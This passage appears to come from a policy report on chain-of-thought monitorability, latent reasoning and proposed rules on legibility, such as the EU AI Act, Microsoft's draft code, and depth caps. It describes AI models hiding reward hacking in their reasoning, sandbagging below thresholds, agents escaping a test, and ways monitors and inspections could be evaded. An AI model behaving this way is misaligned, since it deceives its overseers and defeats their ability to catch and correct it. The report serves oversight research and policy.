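The paper also found that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability, even at the largest scale OpenAI tested. One sandbagging test had seemed to show a drop late in training, but Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced this to chance. They had sampled the model 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, then kept every problem where the intervention appeared to have an effect. About half of such comparisons will come out positive even if the intervention does nothing. They now use 60% of the samples to select problems with a clear effect and the rest to compute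 the score. From about step 600 onwards, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified. The correction therefore removes a sign of decline, but too few problems remained to show that monitorability held up.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* points out that other research has reached different conclusions about the effect of reinforcement learning. The 2025 result also predates GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than earlier models.

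### Solutions that people could check

An earlier OpenAI experiment measured how much accuracy a model loses when its solutions are kept legible. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

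Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were reliable on solutions the model wrote before the training, but became slower and less accurate as the training went on. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, they made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions.

The researchers then used a game to train for checkability. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions were correct. The researchers told a larger model, the prover, to be either helpful or sneaky. They rewarded it for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. In each round, a fresh verifier trained on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

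Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and contractors found the helpful solutions easier to check, although no person had judged solutions during training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than it had at the start. But it still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

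The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions were poor and hard to check. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard to check. If the lower limit holds more widely, this kind of training will need larger verifiers as the models they check grow.

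Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the loss of accuracy, because the model had to use the same text to work out the problem and to explain its solution. They suggest letting one model solve the problem in its own way and training another to turn the result into a clear solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which solutions became more legible without any loss of accuracy. The evidence that legibility improved is qualitative, and the method has not yet been tested with people.

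Separating the two texts works well if the overseer only needs to check the answer, as with a mathematical proof. But if the repair agent chooses Harris Plumbing for one reason and a second model writes a persuasive case for the choice, the manager learns whether Harris is a reasonable choice but not why the agent chose it.

### Training for informative reasoning

The training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* works on the chain of thought itself. The model writes several chains of thought for each question, each followed by an answer. Software then compares how probable each answer is after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all of them:

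reward = log p(answer after its own reasoning) − log (average p(answer after each reasoning)).

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the reasoning reveals a lot about the answer. It reveals nothing, and gets no reward, when the two probabilities are equal. The full version of the reward also divides by the length of the answer. A second term penalises the model when the answers that follow a given chain of thought change, which discourages it from giving its words private meanings.

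The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, to reason more briefly. This made its reasoning harder to monitor, so they then used the new method to make the reasoning easier to monitor again.

| Test | Original accuracy | After shortening | After repair | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 50.4% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 56.3% | 80.2% |
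| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 78.6% | 75.5% | 76.7% | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 77.9% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The repair didn't reduce accuracy in any of these tests. When the researchers applied the method to the original model, accuracy stayed within a point on science and general knowledge and rose by about three points on mathematics.

Accuracy figures leave out the cost of longer reasoning. On the science questions, the original model's average reasoning grew from about 71 sentences to 115, so the developer would pay for roughly 60% more text. A gentler version of the training added about 14%. On a test about harmful requests, however, a smaller model's reasoning became about a tenth shorter. Meanwhile, one monitor's accuracy at predicting whether the response would be safe, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%.

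The method might not carry over to the largest models. Leading developers' models can do more without writing out their reasoning than the open models in these experiments, so their answers may depend less on what they write. The researchers say more work is needed to find out whether the gains survive further training and deliberate evasion. The tests also used single questions. Each answer has to be scored against every chain of thought, so eight samples require 64 scores, and scoring would take much more computation for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

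*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that a chain of thought must contain information about the output for monitoring to work, but that this isn't sufficient, because the monitor may be unable to extract that information.

Other methods reward more specific qualities. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for citing whatever influenced its decision. An AI monitor judges whether the model has done so, so the model may learn to satisfy the monitor instead of being candid. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a model trained only for faithful reasoning gained an average of 1.5 points on a 0-to-4 legibility scale, as judged by another model.

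### Monitorability as a by-product

Ordinary training sometimes improves monitorability without anyone aiming for it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked g-mean² in two small models during 800 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Most of the gain came in the first 300 steps, when the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. The remaining 500 steps changed it by between −0.04 and +0.09.

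Varied data that included practice at following precise instructions gave the best results. When the smaller model trained only on such practice, its general performance fell substantially.

There are good reasons to doubt that developers of the largest models will see this benefit. The two models tested had only 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Leading developers also train their models to reason at length about hard problems, and in further tests on the smaller model, both longer responses and harder problems led to lower average scores. Raising the limit on training responses from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, and training on hard problems produced a score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones.

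The lower score for longer training responses doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding about longer reasoning. OpenAI varied how long a model reasoned after training, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied how long a model's responses could be during training.

The score may also overrate these models. As it rose, the models' attention to the prompt increased, but attention from the answers to the reasoning tended to decrease. The test hints were in the prompt, so a model could score well by mentioning a hint in its reasoning even if that reasoning had little effect on the answer.

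### Leaving the chain of thought alone

Developers who keep the chain of thought out of the reward give up a way to improve their models. Optimizing the reasoning lightly can make a model more capable and better behaved, but optimizing it heavily teaches the model to hide its cheating. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much performance frontier models lose without this training.

There is better evidence of what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run of this kind. The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the rate at which it mentioned hacking stayed about the same.

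Rewarding only the output doesn't completely avoid the problem, but *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* describes two countermeasures. They made models easier to monitor with equal or better task performance in two of three settings.

### When rivals don't pay

Extra tokens cost a developer money whatever its competitors do. A developer may also lose customers or fall behind in research if a rival stops using text and builds a better product. The developer would avoid that second loss if the rival kept using text too.

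Suppose two developers each earn 100 (again, the numbers are illustrative). Keeping text costs a developer 5. If only one drops text, it takes 20 of the other's business. Each developer that drops text also causes 8 of harm to itself and 8 to the other, through accidents and lost public trust. The table shows what one developer ends up with.

| | Rival keeps text | Rival drops text |
|---|---|---|
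| Developer keeps text | 95 | 67 |
| Developer drops text | 112 | 84 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer gains 17 by dropping text. If both drop it, each ends up with 84 instead of the 95 they could have had. The direct cost of 5 is small, and most of the pressure comes from the 20 that moves from one developer to the other.

A small difference can also grow in a race. If keeping text slows a developer's research by 10%, after two years the developer will be about two and a half months behind a rival that started at the same point. That gap could be decisive if customers mostly buy the best model, or if a developer uses each model to help build the next. It matters much less if several companies can sell good models at a profit.

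A mistaken belief about what a rival is doing could start such a race. Pachocki raised this worry about the reporting on Astra and later called for international coordination and stronger safeguards.

### The cost of losing oversight

Dropping text can also harm the developer that does it. In the example, that harm is only 8. If it were above 25, the developer would do better to keep text even if its rival dropped it.

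OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring to find reward hacking in its models, according to Guan and colleagues. Without such monitoring, a developer might keep rewarding an agent for cheating and end up selling an agent that cheats. Investigations would also become slower and less certain than the one into the Hugging Face incident. That investigation was expensive even though the agents had written out much of their reasoning.

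A developer would also have to replace whatever the text contributed to safety. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases and says it has so far relied partly on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that there is currently no promising backup plan, although OpenAI is investing in a combination of other methods. If the replacements don't work, the developer may have to restrict what its agents can do, which could be a greater burden than keeping the text.

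These losses give developers some reason to keep text voluntarily, but probably not enough, because others bear part of the harm, as Hugging Face did. A developer that counts only its own losses will undervalue oversight, even if it estimates those losses correctly.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published a measurement of how much performance frontier models would lose if latent reasoning were banned. Recurrent depth reportedly improved Astra's performance, but outsiders don't know by how much. A fair test would involve training two large models with the same data and computing budget, only one of them with latent reasoning, and comparing them at the same cost per task. It would have to include long agent tasks, where small differences can add up. Few organisations could afford this, and results from small models might not predict the difference in large ones.

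The answer would also depend on what the ban covered. A developer that couldn't run a model's layers twice could build one with more layers, which would take more memory but might perform similarly. A ban on carrying an unreadable state from token to token could be a greater handicap, because the obvious substitute is to write more text. But the handicap might be very small if that text held everything the model needed.

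Better pretraining also lets models do more without writing, so fully protecting written reasoning might mean giving up some progress in pretraining, which would be a far greater sacrifice than using a few extra tokens. draganover asks all leading developers to publish how their models' unwritten reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. With this data, researchers could start to separate the effect of better prediction from that of latent reasoning, and estimate how much monitorability a ban would preserve.

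## What rules have been proposed, and what would they require?

A developer that keeps its channels legible can lose business to rivals that don't. A rule that applied to all developers would ease that pressure. Existing and proposed rules vary greatly in strength. European law mostly requires record-keeping, while a draft code from Microsoft would require its models' reasoning and messages to remain understandable to people.

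### What European law requires

The EU AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically so that people can spot risks and monitor the system. Providers and users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 13 requires the systems to be transparent enough that users can interpret the output and use it properly. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

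These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Suppose an employer uses two agents. One reads CVs and passes its assessments as pieces of KV cache to the other, which ranks the applicants. The log might show that the system read application 212 at 10:02 and ranked it 41st at 10:03. That could satisfy Article 12 even though nobody can read what passed between the agents. Article 13 might be harder to satisfy, since it's difficult to interpret a rank without knowing the reasons for it. A translation tool might be enough, but no court has had to decide, because the duties don't apply yet.

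The Act therefore requires a record (strength (a)) of some events and a limited form of translation on demand (strength (b)) for outputs. None of these articles forbids opaque reasoning or messages. The Act also exempts testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use, so it probably would not have covered the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

### Reporting a loss of legibility

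The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, mentions legibility. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send a report on each of their most advanced models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The report must explain any changes that affect how people assess and reduce the most serious risks. Examples include new architectures that greatly improve a model's capabilities, and a chain of thought that has become less legible to people. A company whose model used recurrent depth might have to report both.

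Constantin notes that the 2025 position paper had asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the code, they report it to the AI Office. But the code doesn't define legibility or set a minimum level of it. A company could report that its new model writes down half as much of its reasoning as the previous one, explain its other safeguards, and release the model. The public might never see the report, because signatories have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

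Signing is voluntary, but the Act requires all providers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The UK AI Security Institute's advice covers more than written reasoning. In their May 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on, design systems to preserve those properties, and invest in newer methods as fallbacks. They identify more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, future systems might store their memories as vectors instead of text, or keep updating their weights between uses. Either change would let an agent carry information from one task to the next without writing anything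 a person could read.

A developer could follow the advice on tracking by publishing each model's opaque serial depth and its results on tests taken without written reasoning. No developer has to do this, because the institute cannot enforce its recommendations.

The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become the dominant design. If developers wouldn't widely adopt it anyway, a ban would have little downside but also little effect. If it offers large gains, a ban would keep more reasoning from becoming opaque, but developers would have a stronger reason to resist or evade the ban.

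### Microsoft's draft code

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has argued for limits on how AI systems communicate. In November 2025, Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* reported his view that people must be able to control AI models in language they understand, which rules out the vectors that models compute with. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a similar point in a 2024 interview with *Noema*. He expected agents to develop their own language eventually, but he opposed letting them communicate and act in ways that people can't understand.

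Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released as a draft on 14 September 2026, turns this idea into rules for models. *MS "AI, 인간 승인 범위에서 작동해야"⋯AI행동강령 공개* (정, 2026) reports that the draft forbids models from hiding or manipulating their reasoning or code, and forbids AI systems from communicating with each other in languages people can't understand. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes a duty to keep reasoning visible at all times. Any agent to which a model delegates work must operate under limits at least as strict as the model's own.

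Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes the rule on records more narrowly. Models must not obscure the traces of their actions or hide information from human auditors, which is different from a duty to be legible. A model that reasons in hidden states because Microsoft built it that way isn't concealing anything, just as someone who thinks silently isn't lying. A ban on concealment governs how a model uses the channels it has, but the model doesn't choose those channels. If Microsoft wants legible reasoning, it also needs a rule for its own engineers.

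Gibson's version would need the usual exemption for computation within a single pass. The rule on communication is easier to apply. A ban on languages that people can't understand would make little sense if it allowed KV caches, even though they may not be a language in the ordinary sense.

Hennis reports that a model must fail at its task rather than meaningfully violate the code. Suppose the property company's repair agent runs on a Microsoft model, and the plumbing firm's agent will negotiate only by exchanging caches. Under the draft, the repair agent would have to give up the booking and tell the manager. The manager would then have to phone the plumber, a small example of the extra work that a legibility requirement can create.

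Microsoft could also undermine the rule on reasoning if it penalised a model in training whenever a monitor flagged the model's chain of thought. The model might learn to hide its cheating, as one did in OpenAI's 2025 experiment.

The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models. According to Hennis, it does not extend to other companies' models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them, and it leaves legal and contractual duties unchanged. A Microsoft product could therefore follow the code when an MAI model answers but not when another model does. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet using the principles in training. The company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide the models it develops from 2027.

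### What other developers have promised

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links oversight to what a model can do. It proposes that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought once the model can reason well enough about its own situation to get around basic oversight. For a higher level, at which the model could undermine human control even with that monitor in place, the framework offers no settled safeguard and describes finding one as a subject of research.

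Pachocki's statement that OpenAI's models were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth covers only the models the company had at the time and doesn't commit it to a limit for later models.

Developers can also break their own rules by accident. Many try to keep the chain of thought from affecting the reward, but in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given its scoring software access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders learned of this only because Anthropic found the error and reported it.

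### A ban on latent reasoning, or a limit on depth

The industry standard that Kokotajlo called for after the Astra report could either ban certain designs or cap opaque serial depth.

The basic case for a ban, given in the forum essay *What is neuralese?*, is that a ban would keep reasoning in a form that people, and weaker but more trusted models, can check for signs of harmful intent.

A workable ban might forbid information to travel from a high layer back to a low one except as readable text. A ban on passing any unreadable information from one token to the next would be too broad, because every ordinary language model does that through its KV cache. But a cache entry made at layer 40 affects only layer 40 and the layers above it at later positions, so the narrower rule would permit ordinary models. It would still forbid Coconut-style steps, loops and vector memories.

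Inspectors could check this rule by looking at a model's design, without arguing about numbers. A ban also prevents gradual erosion. If each new model may be twice as deep as the one before, every step looks modest, but five doublings multiply the depth by 32. And competitors can agree on a ban more easily than on a particular figure.

The main objection to a ban is that it treats similar models differently. Under the formula from Sheffield and colleagues, each layer of a model with Llama 3 70B's dimensions adds 82 steps for a text of 8,192 tokens.

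| Design | Opaque serial depth | Under a ban on loops | Under a cap of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 layers, run once | 9,840 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 60 layers, run twice | 9,840 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 240 layers, run once | 19,680 | Allowed | Forbidden |

The cap treats the first two designs alike and catches the third. But nobody can yet justify 10,000 over 8,000 or 15,000, because nobody knows how much depth a model needs to plan something dangerous. A cap would also need a fixed reference point. "Twice GPT-4's depth" is one, but OpenAI hasn't published that depth, so other companies couldn't tell whether they complied.

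The exact cap matters less for the designs that critics fear most. Three loops of the Llama model come to about 20,000 steps, while a long run of Coconut-style steps reaches millions. A rule could ban any unreadable state whose depth keeps growing as the model works, and set a generous cap for loops. A cap of either 50,000 or 500,000 steps would separate a few loops from a long unwritten chain of reasoning. The lower cap would leave less room to expand the loop later, and that expansion was Greenblatt's main worry about Astra.

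Neither a ban nor a cap on depth would stop models from doing more within a single pass as pretraining improves. To address that, a rule would have to measure performance. For example, a developer might need extra safeguards once a model can solve, without writing anything down, problems that take a person ten minutes. By UK AISI's estimates for mathematics, Astra would have been the first model the institute tested to cross that line.

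A performance threshold tracks the risk more closely than depth does, but it is easier to dispute. A model that had seen some of the problems in training could exceed the threshold without being able to reason that well, and a model that deliberately underperformed could stay below it. It therefore makes more sense to use a high score as a trigger for closer monitoring than to use a low score as proof that a model is safe.

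### Which channels the rules cover

| Rule | Inputs | Internal reasoning | Messages between agents | Actions | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Logged where relevant to risk | No duty to keep it legible | No duty to keep them legible | Logged, and a person can intervene | Providers and users of high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice | No legibility rule | Developer reports reduced legibility | No legibility rule | No legibility rule | Companies that sign |
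| Microsoft's draft | Outside content carries no authority by default | Models may not hide it | People must be able to understand them | Models may not obscure the traces | Microsoft's own models |
| UK AISI's advice | Not a separate concern | Developers preserve and track what oversight relies on | The same | The same | Nobody |
| Ban on latent reasoning | Not covered | Long reasoning stays in text | Covered only if the ban includes caches | Not covered | Companies that agree, or that a law names |
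| Cap on opaque serial depth | Not covered | Limits each unwritten stretch | Covered only if it counts agents together | Not covered | The same |

The entries on messages depend on what counts as one system. Suppose four agents each stay within a cap of 10,000 steps but pass caches to one another. All four comply if an inspector measures them separately, but up to 40,000 steps might pass along the whole chain before anything readable appears. A rule that capped each agent separately would encourage developers to split one opaque model into several.

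None of the rules would make inputs legible, and radar or lidar data could hardly be made so. Strength (a) suits these inputs better, but storing them is a problem. At eight hours of driving a day, the delivery van's lidar would generate about 84 terabytes in six months. A rule for such vehicles would have to specify what to keep, perhaps the minute before every hard stop and a random sample of the rest. Companies can afford to save web pages and documents exactly as the agent received them.

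### Checking compliance

An inspector could check whether a company follows a record-keeping rule by picking random payments from its bank statements and asking the company for the matching log entries. Starting from the logs would be a weaker test, because the inspector couldn't pick a payment that was never logged.

To check a ban or a cap on depth, an inspector needs to see the model's design. Under the AI Act, the Commission can already request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The inspector would also have to confirm that the company is running the model it declared. An ordinary model's probabilities for the next token depend only on its weights and the text so far, so the inspector could take logged requests at random, run the declared model on the same text, and compare the probabilities. A hidden loop or an extra memory should produce differences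 larger than rounding errors. If an undeclared system handled 1% of the traffic, a random sample of 300 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one that it handled.

This requires the model's weights, which companies guard closely, so the check might have to take place on the company's own machines. Any agreement between developers would probably require some disclosure. In an interview reported in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Suleyman said that coordination between developers would mean revealing to third parties how capable their models are.

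Inspectors could begin by measuring the size of messages between agents. A 200-token message is about one kilobyte as English text but about 30 megabytes as a KV cache. Even a message compressed to eight hidden states, each with 3,584 16-bit numbers, is 57 kilobytes. Large transfers don't prove latent communication, since agents also send photos and companies already move caches between servers to save computation. Inspectors would have to ask what each large transfer was for.

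Auditors can't use size to detect ordinary words with private meanings, which Microsoft's draft would presumably also forbid. They could try the rewording test on a sample of messages, but it misses signals in the content.

All these checks also depend on knowing which systems a company runs. Developers use their most advanced agents internally before they sell them, and a company trying to evade a ban could use latent reasoning only in its own research. Inspectors could compare the computation the company's chips performed with what its declared systems needed. A large unexplained gap would justify questions, but a small group of agents could easily go unnoticed in a data centre that serves millions of customers.
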